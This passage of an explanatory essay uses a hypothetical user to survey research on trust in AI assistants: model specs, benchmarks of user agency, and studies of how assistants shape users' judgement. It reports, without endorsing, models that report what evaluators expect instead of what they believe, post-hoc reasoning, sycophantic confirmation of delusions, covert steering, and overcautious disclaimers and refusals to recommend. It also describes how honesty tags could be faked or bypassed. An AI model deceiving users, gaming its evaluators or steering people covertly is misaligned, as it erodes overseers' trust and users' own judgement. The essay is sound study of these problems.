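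Their other requirement, epistemic access, is that people can examine and dispute an answer. Hanna should be able to see which sentence of the leaflet supports the claim, find out why the assistant consulted that leaflet rather than another, and correct the answer if the source doesn't support it. A citation alone is not enough, because she may be unable to tell whether the source supports the claim. Karnatak and colleagues illustrate these requirements with cases from law, medicine and hiring. They present a standard for judging systems but have not measured whether meeting it leads people to better decisions.

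Current models have particular trouble with humility. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, cites studies in which models misjudged the limits of their knowledge and gave overconfident answers. Models also often fail to distinguish between established fact, inference, opinion and speculation. Some of the cited studies are several years old, so newer models may do better.

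Marchal and colleagues propose that an AI agent should state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. Hanna's assistant might say, "I think your father can manage at home, but not if he needs help at night." She can check whether he does by asking him or staying overnight. This is more useful to her than a paragraph of reasons because she knows where to look for a mistake.

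Outsiders can measure a model's overconfidence without access to its internal workings. If an assistant gives 90% confidence to each of 200 statements about care rules and 140 of them are correct, it was right 70% of the time. Hanna could then trust its next 90% rating less, at least on that subject.

The direction an assistant leans is much harder to find out. Suppose it nudges people in Hanna's position towards moving in 60 cases out of 100, when an even-handed adviser would do so in 50. Her conversation would look like ordinary advice, because the lean appears only across many conversations, which the provider can see and she can't. Earp and colleagues stress that the provider is part of the relationship, so a lean might come from its instructions or commercial interests as easily as from the training data. People are also bad at noticing such influence, and even analysts can be unaware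 that an agent has shaped their conclusions.

### An honest answer can be false

The third condition is that Hanna can ask the assistant about its limits and leanings, which would make them easier to know. Honesty means saying what one believes, and truthfulness means saying what is true, though people often treat them as the same thing. If the assistant tells Hanna, based on its best information, that the allowance continues after a move, but the rules changed yesterday, its answer is honest but false. If it believes that the allowance will stop but, to please her, says it will continue, its answer is dishonest even if the new rules happen to make it true.

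*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference between truthful and honest answers. An answer about a variable, such as whether the allowance continues, is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable, given everything it observes. Any system can therefore be honest, even one that knows too little to always be truthful.

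This definition requires less than Hanna might expect. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.4 to her father wanting a live-in carer, 0.35 to a day carer and 0.25 to no carer. Under this definition, "He'll want a live-in carer" is the honest answer, even though the assistant thinks it is probably wrong. An honest best guess therefore still needs the humility that Karnatak and colleagues ask for.

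### Why perfect marks don't guarantee honesty

Friedl and colleagues study the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to honestly report what it knows. A variable is latent for someone who can't observe it directly. Their example is Neptune, whose existence astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. AI systems may come to know much that is latent for the people who question them, either because they have more data or because they make better use of the same data.

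The natural way to train an AI to be honest is to reward true answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a system that is capable enough and has enough information will always guess correctly, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. In that case, trainers who reward truth also reward honesty.

Trainers can reward only what they can judge. Suppose an assistant learns to read hospital letters, and doctors mark its answers to 1,000 questions about whether a patient can safely live alone. The doctors mark every answer correctly. An assistant that reports its own best judgement, and is good at this, gets full marks, but so does one that reports what the doctors would conclude. Then both read a letter about Hanna's father, which mentions two drugs with a rare interaction that doctors usually miss. The first assistant warns Hanna, while the second tells her that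 her father is safe because a doctor would have said so.

Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an evaluation simulator, and its marks don't distinguish it from the honest assistant. Under their impossibility theorem, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce the simulator if the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely.

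A companion result is more worrying in practice. Suppose the doctors get 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong, always by missing the same interaction. The honest assistant now scores 950 and the simulator 1,000. Under the result's assumptions, if evaluators make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system fully capable of earning the reward becomes a simulator and is therefore dishonest. Human raters do make predictable mistakes, including the preference for agreeable answers that Shapira and colleagues analysed.

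How much this matters for a real assistant depends on the assumptions Friedl and colleagues make. They assume that the system acts optimally under every change in its circumstances, which no existing system does. They also assume that it divides the world into the same variables as its trainers, that it makes no mistakes about what it observes, and that every question clearly refers to one variable. These last three assumptions mostly make the problem of honesty easier than it really is, so dropping them doesn't solve it.

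The assumption that training does not favour any one of several equally capable systems is easier to dispute, because actual training may favour some ways of scoring well over others. It could favour honesty if reporting one's own judgement is simpler to learn than modelling a panel of doctors, and work against honesty if modelling the doctors is easier. Nobody yet knows which is more common. The theorem also covers only feedback on behaviour, so a method that examined the network's internal workings could in principle tell the two assistants apart. Friedl and colleagues name this as a direction for research but offer no solution.

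### What models report about themselves

The theorem covers questions about the outside world. Questions about the assistant are at least as hard, because trainers can't look up the right answer to "why did you suggest that trip first?" either. To answer well, the assistant would need to introspect, meaning its report would have to depend on its own internal state and not just on what people have written about similar systems.

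The evidence on how well AI systems know themselves is mixed. Marchal and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that report early signs that frontier models can monitor their own thinking, along with the studies in which models misjudge what they know. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports negative results on a simpler skill, self-recognition. These findings can all be correct, because a system might have usable information about how likely its answer is to be right but none about why it gave that answer, just as people can often tell that they know a name without knowing how they remember it.

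Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Marchal and colleagues, citing experiments from 2023 and 2025, warn that this reasoning can be a plausible explanation for an answer the model had already reached, even though it looks like a direct view of how the model got there.

Researchers can catch some of these cases by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. Suppose the assistant compares two carers 100 times, with Mrs Okafor listed first, and recommends her 70 times. With the order reversed, it recommends her 30 times. The order has evidently influenced many of the recommendations, so if every explanation mentions her experience and none mentions the order, the explanations leave out a real cause. The test shows that the explanations are unreliable as a group, but it can't show Hanna whether the one she received was accurate.

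A model's statements about its values raise the same doubt. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, asked 11 models in five ways what an AI needs to function well, and sorted the answers into six themes, including performance, social good, and ethics and responsibility. They then compared how 75 models and 376 people weighed these themes. Most models ranked them in the same order as people, but some exaggerated the differences. If people scored three priorities 9, 8 and 7, for example, such a model might score them 9, 5 and 1. Larger and newer models did not consistently match people's weightings more closely.

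Each model's answers were also very stable, but this doesn't show that they were sincere, because a well-rehearsed answer is stable too. Lau and colleagues note that they measured what models state, not what they do, and cite a 2025 study in which models' stated values differed from the values that guided their actions. A stated profile is a reasonable starting point for questions, but a poor substitute for watching what the assistant does with Hanna's messages.

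Statements about consciousness are the extreme case. Suppose Hanna asks whether the assistant minds being talked to at three in the morning. Its trainers don't know whether it can mind anything, so they can't have rewarded an answer for being correct, only for seeming appropriate to them. The assistant will deny or profess feelings as it was trained to, whether or not it has any, so neither response settles the matter. Friedl and colleagues also raise the possibility that a question refers to nothing in a system's model of the world, in which case it is unclear what an honest answer would be. "Do you mind?" could be such a question. For now, the assistant can say that nobody knows, which is the answer best supported by the evidence.

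### Why an AI might not believe people

The fourth condition receives the least attention. People constantly lie to AI systems, often for good reasons. Developers invent emergencies, crimes and tempting offers to see how a model behaves before release. They also choose its training data, and no law forbids defrauding it. A model that has learned these facts has grounds to doubt much of what it is told. That could hurt Hanna, because an assistant that mistakes her father's fall for a test might respond to it differently.

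Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* tries to fix part of this problem. Forethought, a research organisation, is mainly interested in future systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended. A company might want to offer such a system a deal, such as something it wants in return for its help, but the offer is useless if the system can't believe it. The draft adds that people may have obligations to these systems, and that early cooperation could set a useful precedent. It presents itself as a rough research note for discussion and builds on a proposal by the researcher Lukas Finnveden.

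The central device is a pair of honesty tags, two special strings of text that mark the start and end of a statement. The company commits to never deliberately deceiving a model with anything between them. It would use the tags rarely, when a model might otherwise doubt something important, so the lack of tags doesn't suggest that a message is a lie.

Training would teach the model what the tags mean and how to tell them from close imitations. Only a few designated administrators could use them, and software would strip them from everything that customers or other staff send to the model. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log each quarter and publish a report. Whistleblowers would have protection.

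There are two exceptions. Pre-training text may contain the tags next to false statements, because the model should see real discussions of the policy, including any violations. The company may also test a model with false tagged statements if that model has to withstand arbitrary inputs and the company can't filter out the tags. It must then train that model not to rely on the tags.

The filtering has to be strict because the tags' value depends almost entirely on how rarely they are misused. Suppose a model receives 1,000 offers that claim to come from its developer, and only one is genuine. Without tags, it should give each offer a 0.1% probability of being genuine. If the genuine offer carries the tags and so does one in every 1,000 false ones, the model sees about one true and one false tagged offer, so it should give a tagged offer a probability of about 50%. If only one false offer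 in 100,000 carries the tags, that probability rises to 99%.

### What could defeat the tags

An outsider who learned the strings and got past the filter could lie to the model while posing as the company. Keeping the strings secret makes this harder, but publishing them gives the model more evidence that the policy is real. Forethought considers publishing only a hash, a kind of mathematical fingerprint, so that a model could check a secret string against it. But a model would probably need an outside tool for this, and the company could fake the tool's answer. Filtering also fails when people run the model on computers that the company doesn't control.

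Researchers could undermine the policy without using the tags, by convincing a model that another company built it and is making its own solemn promise of honesty. Forethought therefore wants models in ordinary use to know the real policy and to think of it when someone offers a deal. For experimental models that don't know the policy, the developer would promise not to make deceptive offers of cooperation, which would rule out some useful safety experiments. Developers can also plant beliefs through further training or by altering a model's internal activity, and then there is no statement for the tags to enclose. The draft describes its view on this as tentative.

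The main problem is that nearly all the evidence reaches the model through the company whose honesty is in question. Forethought wants the training data to include the company's real logs and internal discussions, and hopes that advanced models could tell these from forgeries or would consider such an elaborate forgery unlikely. This hope is plausible for a policy that has been publicly debated for years, but less so for a new one, and even less so if the company can quietly change it. The draft does not specify which commitments would bind the company most firmly or how it could revise them. It suggests that a company might sign a contract to pay penalties for violations, which would give outsiders a reason to monitor it.

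In the draft, the company also states that it intends to compensate AI systems that are harmed by helping it, especially if it deceived them. To make this possible, it would keep the weights of its deployed models, the numbers that make up a trained network. The company assumes only that AI systems might be capable of suffering harm.

None of this helps Hanna directly, because the filter would remove the tags from her messages. The honesty clauses developers already write for their models mostly concern what the model tells people, and the draft covers only what the company tells the model. The assistant will have to rely on ordinary precautions for what users tell it. It can accept what Hanna says about her day without question, and ask her to confirm on her phone before it sends a letter she can't take back. That protects her from her brother without treating her as a suspect. If the assistant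 doubted her more than that, it would fail the first condition in order to meet the fourth.

### What anyone can check today

Hanna can check the first condition more fully than any other. She can read what the assistant has recorded about her, correct it, and see whether the assistant then acts differently. She can also tell the assistant about a decision it didn't predict and see whether it complies. Neither check requires her to know how the system works or whether any part of it is conscious.

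For the second condition, Hanna needs help from people with more data. Independent testers can check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, look up its citations, and swap the order of the options to test for bias. But they test the model under their own instructions, and the provider may give Hanna's assistant different ones. Unless the provider lets outsiders examine those instructions and a sample of real conversations, she has to trust the provider about whose interests the advice serves.

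How well Hanna can check the assistant's statements about itself depends on the kind of statement. She can easily verify "I have not read your father's latest letter" if the assistant keeps a log of what it opened, so she should prefer assistants that keep one. Swap tests can discredit an explanation such as "I suggested the trip because you seemed undecided", but they can't confirm it. No current test would justify taking "I only want what is best for you" at its word, and the sentence would sound the same coming from an evaluation simulator.

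The fourth condition depends almost entirely on the assistant trusting its developer. An outside auditor could inspect the developer's log of tagged statements, but the assistant would still learn of the audit from text the developer supplied. People face a milder form of this problem when they read a newspaper, but they can compare it with other papers and occasionally go and check for themselves. Access to sources the developer doesn't control would help the assistant somewhat, if it had some way of knowing that it was really consulting them.

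## Written rules for assistants and how well models follow them

Hanna could also read the rules that her assistant's developer wrote for it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave, in which they commit to respecting people's decisions. She can compare the assistant's behaviour with these rules even though she can't watch its training.

Anthropic's document, which it calls a constitution, became known before the company published it. According to Willison's *Claude’s new constitution* (2026), Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to output a long text about its values that was not part of its standing instructions. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used the text in training, and Anthropic published the full constitution, more than 35,000 tokens long, in January 2026. OpenAI has published its Model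 Spec since 2024 and revises it often. It issued one edition in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), and its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced another in December, with added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

### How a rule gets into a model

A developer can train a model by having a grader compare its answers with the written rules, as Anthropic did with its invented relationship problems. To teach respect for decisions like Hanna's, the developer could invent a user who asks the assistant to send a letter accepting a job when accepting looks unwise, and reward an answer that sends the letter over one that stalls.

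Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude to read, and it generally prefers explaining its reasons to setting strict rules. It worries that a model may learn unintended lessons from a narrow rule. For example, if Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about people. Anthropic concedes that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. It therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one against helping to build weapons that could cause mass casualties.

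OpenAI relies more on ranking. Every instruction has one of five levels of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. They are followed by system rules, which OpenAI sets, then developers' instructions, users' instructions, and finally guidelines, which even a hint can override. For example, a request for realistic pirate talk implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that smarter models will still need such rules, because intelligence alone doesn't settle how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate and the model would make all those choices.

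That argument seems right to methodical readers, and it is the better one for Hanna in one respect, since with a ranking she knows in advance whose instruction takes priority. But a ranking won't help an assistant notice that she is exhausted. Judgement might, though it depends on the assistant's own impression of her.

### Four commitments, applied to the job

The two companies mostly agree on autonomy. Anthropic wants Claude to respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If someone chooses a risky personal venture, Claude can voice concern but should accept that the choice is theirs. OpenAI aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as this is safe and feasible. So if Hanna tells her assistant on Thursday to send the acceptance, it may object first under either document, but it should then send it, even if it expects her to regret the move.

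The differences are larger when another company supplies the assistant. Suppose Hanna uses one that a recruitment agency built on Claude or GPT. With either model, the agency's instructions would normally outrank hers. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. Anthropic lets developers limit what Claude does but not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the agency's instructions, Claude should by default tell Hanna what it can't help with, so that she can look elsewhere, and it should not use false urgency to get her to sign.

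A rule about wellbeing is harder to write. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" without being paternalistic, and counts lecturing, condescension and needless warnings as failures. It accepts the kinds of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. Claude could therefore mention Hanna's sleepless nights, but could not withhold her letter because of them. Claude still has to guess what she would endorse on reflection, which is a long-standing problem with informed preferences.

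OpenAI treats paternalism largely as a question of how easily people can change the defaults, so it prefers to put as many rules as possible at the lowest level, where they are easiest to change. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. The company also commits to training its models to benefit users, not to increase revenue or the time users spend in the product without benefit to them. These rules protect Hanna from being lectured, but they don't settle when the assistant should raise something she hasn't asked about.

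Anthropic defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may appeal to emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It is a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects that she would be upset to find out. An assistant passes this test if it mentions the father's second fall once, when Hanna asks about the risks of leaving, but not if it brings up the fall with every flat listing, because she would be angry to discover the pattern. Like the openness test, this one is better at catching hidden pressure than an obvious guilt trip.

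OpenAI makes manipulation a red line in all its deployments and says it will not allow uses of its models that undermine human autonomy. Its first Model Spec had a blunter default, which *Introducing the Model Spec* lists as "Don't try to change anyone's mind". That rule would be easy to check, but taken literally, it would stop the assistant from arguing with Hanna when she is wrong about the care allowance.

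Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions, partly because Claude talks with so many people that small nudges could affect a whole society. OpenAI makes objectivity a default that only an explicit instruction can override, and promises never to use its own system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. Developers who build on the models have more freedom. For example, Anthropic lets them turn off the balance requirement for a debating app.

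Reasonable people disagree about whether a grown daughter owes her father daily care, and although the question isn't party-political, an even-handed assistant would give Hanna the best case for each view. But she asked whether she should go, and Anthropic regards a deliberately vague answer, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. On a fair reading, Claude may tell her what it thinks and why, provided it makes clear which parts of the answer depend on her values.

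### Scoring 25 assistants on agency

HumanAgencyBench, a benchmark by Sturgeon and colleagues, tests this kind of conduct without reference to any developer's rules. They define agency as a capacity to shape one's future, and from that definition they derived six behaviours that should support it. The table shows the average score of all 25 assistants on each behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
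|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for help but leaves out something crucial | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of conventional benefits like money | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Writes a dense paragraph containing one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
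| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer, but not the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a relationship, for example as boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

For each behaviour, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate queries from handwritten examples and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 clusters of similar queries and used the most typical query from each cluster, giving 3,000 test queries across the six behaviours. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then marked the answers. Every answer starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault. In the learning tests, an answer loses 7 points for giving away the solution, 5 for offering a method that requires no thought from the user, and 4 for asking no guiding questions. One reply to a statistics student had 18 points of deductions and scored 0, the minimum.

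Anthropic's models supported agency most overall. When users asked for an important decision to be made for them, its models averaged 59.5%, compared with 42.5% for Google's, 30.3% for Meta's, 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest for encouraging learning, at 62.0%, while OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, scored 42.9%. xAI's models scored highest for correcting misinformation, at 50.6%.

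Yet Anthropic came last on avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1%, while Meta scored 56.2% and xAI 52.0%. The test measures something milder than the manipulation Anthropic's constitution forbids. An assistant loses points if it steers a user away from the palindromes and towards the money, even if it argues openly. Similarly, if Hanna refused the job because she disliked the new city's station, an assistant that kept returning to the salary would be failing to take her reason seriously. That is a real fault, but it is different from secretly playing on her fears. The Claude models in the test also came out before Anthropic published the constitution, so their scores can't show whether the published text works.

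Scores also changed sharply between model generations. On keeping social boundaries, they fell from 89–94% for Claude 3.5 models to 12–24% for Claude 4 models. On asking clarifying questions, they rose. Twelve older models scored under 10%, while the four newest in the study (GPT-5, its Thinking version, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored between 62% and 81%. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several models since, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but there appears to be no public run of the benchmark that covers them.

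### What the raters agreed on

A model that marks other models could score answers in an idiosyncratic way, so Sturgeon and colleagues ran several checks. Three other models re-marked the answers of 20 assistants and ranked the assistants in nearly the same order as o3 had. Then, in a preregistered study, whose plan they filed in advance, 468 people recruited online assessed 900 answers, with about five people per answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32.

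This is decent evidence that o3 applies the criteria much as people do on average. It doesn't show that the criteria are right, because the raters worked from almost the same instructions as the model. The figure of 0.32 is also low, which means that people often disagreed about whether an answer had supported someone's agency, even with a list of faults in front of them.

The decision tests show why. Models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action, which lost them points. Marking this down is sensible when a user has promised, after one brief exchange, to do whatever the assistant says. But suppose Hanna has thought about the job for weeks, discussed it with her father and now wants a frank opinion to argue with. A recommendation with reasons would help her more than a polite refusal, and the decision would still be hers. An assistant that always declines to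 recommend anything would score well on these tests but leave her without the advice that Claude is supposed to give under Anthropic's constitution.

Similar doubts apply to the benchmark's treatment of relationships. An assistant loses points for agreeing to be someone's companion, although Anthropic allows developers of companion apps to turn on such personas. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would consider agreeing appropriate.

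A model can earn points both by resisting the user and by obeying, so an overall average is hard to interpret. xAI's models did well on the four behaviours that mostly fit with following instructions, and worst on the two that require the most resistance, which concern decisions and relationships. A person choosing an assistant would learn more from the six separate scores than from their average.

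The tests also have practical limits. A language model wrote them, all in English, and each consists of one message and one reply, so they would miss an assistant that steers Hanna a little every evening. Results may also differ for commercial assistants, which nearly always run with added instructions. One Claude 3.5 model that usually asked clarifying questions did so much less often after almost any addition to the query, such as a word limit. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use the scores as training targets, because a model trained on them could learn to end every reply with a question and decline to make any decision for the user, including which removal firm to book.

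### Whether models obey their own developers

A more modest test is whether a model follows its own developer's published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests for "three-way consistency", meaning that a company's model should satisfy the company's rules when the company's own model is the judge. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each rule, and the researchers selected 20 per rule (2,360 in total) to draw out both good and bad answers. The judge then decided whether each answer complied.

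Anthropic's models followed their company's rules in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. Averaging scores from three companies' judge models made little difference, so the results weren't simply due to models judging themselves leniently. But each company's models were tested against different rules. Anthropic's came from its 2023 constitution, a much earlier document than the present one, and Google's from a 2022 research project called Sparrow. The figures also don't show how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to provoke failures as well as successes.

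The results for individual rules are more relevant to Hanna. GPT-4.1 scored below its own average on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better at presenting varied political opinions. Ahmed and colleagues suggest this may be due to a change of policy. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI had embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

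Some failures came from the wording of a rule. One OpenAI rule required the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but with a disclaimer and only generic advice. Several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant, although the situation called for CPR. Such a mark does little damage in an audit, but if a judge this literal supplied the reward in training, a model could learn to give Hanna a disclaimer instead of telling her how to help her father.

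OpenAI has since published its own test, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The last two differ by only about 12 conversations, which could be chance. Part of the gain since GPT-4o is an artefact, because the test includes rules that OpenAI wrote after training the older models.

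OpenAI gives several reasons why its models still depart from the Spec. The Spec's text may be up to three months ahead of the models' training, no training covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. The test can't detect much of this, because its conversations are short, simple and free of tricks. With fewer than three conversations per clause, it also provides little evidence about any single rule.

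In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan wants developers to describe how they get models to follow their specs and to report how well they succeed. An overall percentage would be of limited use to Hanna. The 87% in OpenAI's test, for example, partly reflects whether a poetry bot sticks to a single haiku. She would need to know how often the assistant carries out a decision after arguing against it, and whether it still does so at the end of a long conversation.

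## What happens to people's judgement when they use AI assistants

Even if an assistant follows every rule its developer wrote, Hanna could still end up judging less well for herself. Tests such as HumanAgencyBench grade an assistant's answers, so they can't show what people do with them. Three studies from 2026 examined the effects on users. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 professional analysts work with AI agents whose opinions had been secretly assigned by coin flip. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments on whether people still admit ignorance when an AI can supply an answer.

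The analysts' trial and the five experiments randomly assigned people to conditions, so they can show what the AI caused. The conversation study was observational, so it can show roughly how common a pattern is but not what caused it. People at Anthropic led the conversation study and the trial, both of which examined Anthropic's own system. Marcoccia and her colleagues, who work at universities in Paris, Rome and Milan, tested a model from another company, StepFun.

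### What the conversation study measured

Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of situational disempowerment, which can occur separately. If the assistant confirmed Hanna's mistake about the care allowance, it would distort her beliefs. If it told her every evening that a good daughter stays, until she stopped asking herself what she thought, it would distort her value judgement. If she let it write a refusal that didn't express her position, her action would be out of line with her values, even though she saw the facts clearly and knew what she cared about.

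Situational disempowerment concerns what happens to a person rather than which abilities she keeps, so a lost skill matters only if she needs it to see her situation accurately, judge it by her values or act on them. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS, for example, isn't disempowered by that loss.

A transcript rarely shows what somebody values, so the study mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what she understands about her own health. The doctor could disempower her, but whether he does depends on whether he acts in what she considers her best interest. The researchers counted actual harm only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as a user regretting a message or describing how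 they had acted on a false belief.

The conversations date from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out those irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. On a sample that people had also rated, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of theirs.

| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
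|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Each severe kind therefore appears in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% of them is still 76,000. Most of what Hanna does would rate lower on the scale. Asking once whether to send a message now counts as mild potential for distorted action, while regularly asking what to do about important matters would be moderate.

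These rates could be too low, because the screening step missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations in a validation test, and people who regret following advice often don't return to tell the chatbot. But rare events are also easy to overcount. If the process wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the figure for beliefs. Agreement to within one level on a validation sample can't rule that out. Sharma and colleagues say that readers shouldn't treat the rates as precise.

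### Where it happens and what it looks like

The overall rates are low partly because people often use Claude for technical work. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The share was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for health and for society and culture. For conversations about a father, a brother and a move, 8% is therefore a better guide than one in 1,000, though it includes moderate cases.

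In conversations that could distort beliefs, the assistant most often enthusiastically confirmed what the user already thought, and it rarely made things up outright. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. These conversations tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation. In some of the worst cases, Claude agreed over dozens of exchanges that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting the user.

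When users wanted help with a value judgement, they nearly always asked for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong, and the assistant often judged someone's character. It called partners toxic or narcissistic after hearing one side of a quarrel. When users wanted help deciding what to do, it typically wrote complete scripts. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and received exact wording, emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. If Hanna asks in one evening what her brother really thinks of her leaving, whether he is being selfish and how to answer him, she is asking about a fact, a value judgement and an action.

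The study also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it to get through the day, and being in distress. Roughly one conversation in 300 showed severe distress. When these circumstances were more severe, conversations more often had disempowerment potential and showed signs of actual harm. The circumstances are therefore useful warning signs, but this doesn't establish that they cause the harm. The same model also rated the circumstances and the disempowerment from the same transcript, so its rating of one could have raised its rating of the other.

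### A rise over a year, and what users approve of

Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. People also brought up more high-risk topics, but the share rose within those topics too, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase.

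The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. The people who leave ratings may also have changed, which could produce a rise even if the assistant's behaviour didn't change. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 300 are complaints about faulty code and 30 have disempowerment potential, which is 3%. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100 and everything else stays the same, those 30 conversations become 3.75% of the total. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any single cause.

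The ratings also depended on whether harm was visible. Conversations with any of the three kinds of disempowerment potential received above-average approval. But approval was well below average where the transcript showed that someone had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs, partly because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret. Where users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, approval stayed above average. Most of these users still held the beliefs, so they had less reason to report a problem than someone who regrets sending a message. For example, a user who wrongly thinks her neighbours are spying on her will be grateful to the assistant for helping her see it.

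Training directly on such ratings would reward some of this behaviour. The researchers therefore tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 invented conversations in which a user invites a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers selected the answer that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these candidates. As the sets grew, the share of disempowering answers did not rise much, but it did not fall either.

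This is somewhat reassuring, because the preference model did not favour such answers even though users seemed to. But it didn't penalise them either, so ordinary training of this kind would probably leave the problem about the same. The test also has a weakness that affects much of this research. Its automatic grader sometimes passed one answer and failed another with identical advice because the first added a phrase like "but you know best". Such a phrase is easy to add and probably does little to protect anyone's judgement.

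Outsiders can't check the conversations, which Anthropic has good reasons to keep private. But the company published the prompts it used to rate them, so another developer could repeat the study on its own users' conversations. Until one does, the rates apply only to Claude and the people who choose it.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people who use AI for expert work usually assume that the agent does the calculations while they make the important decisions themselves. The paper's trial tested this assumption on people who estimate causes and effects from data for a living. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether its advisory programme worked and whether to extend it to all members.

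The task included four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists the decisions. *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report on the trial from Obozrevatel, gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

| Decision | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
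| Weight of each farm | By how much it produces, or the same for every farm | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences between farms, or comparing how much each group changed | 82% |
| Farms to include | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for its option, without misrepresenting the data, and concede if the evidence went against that option.

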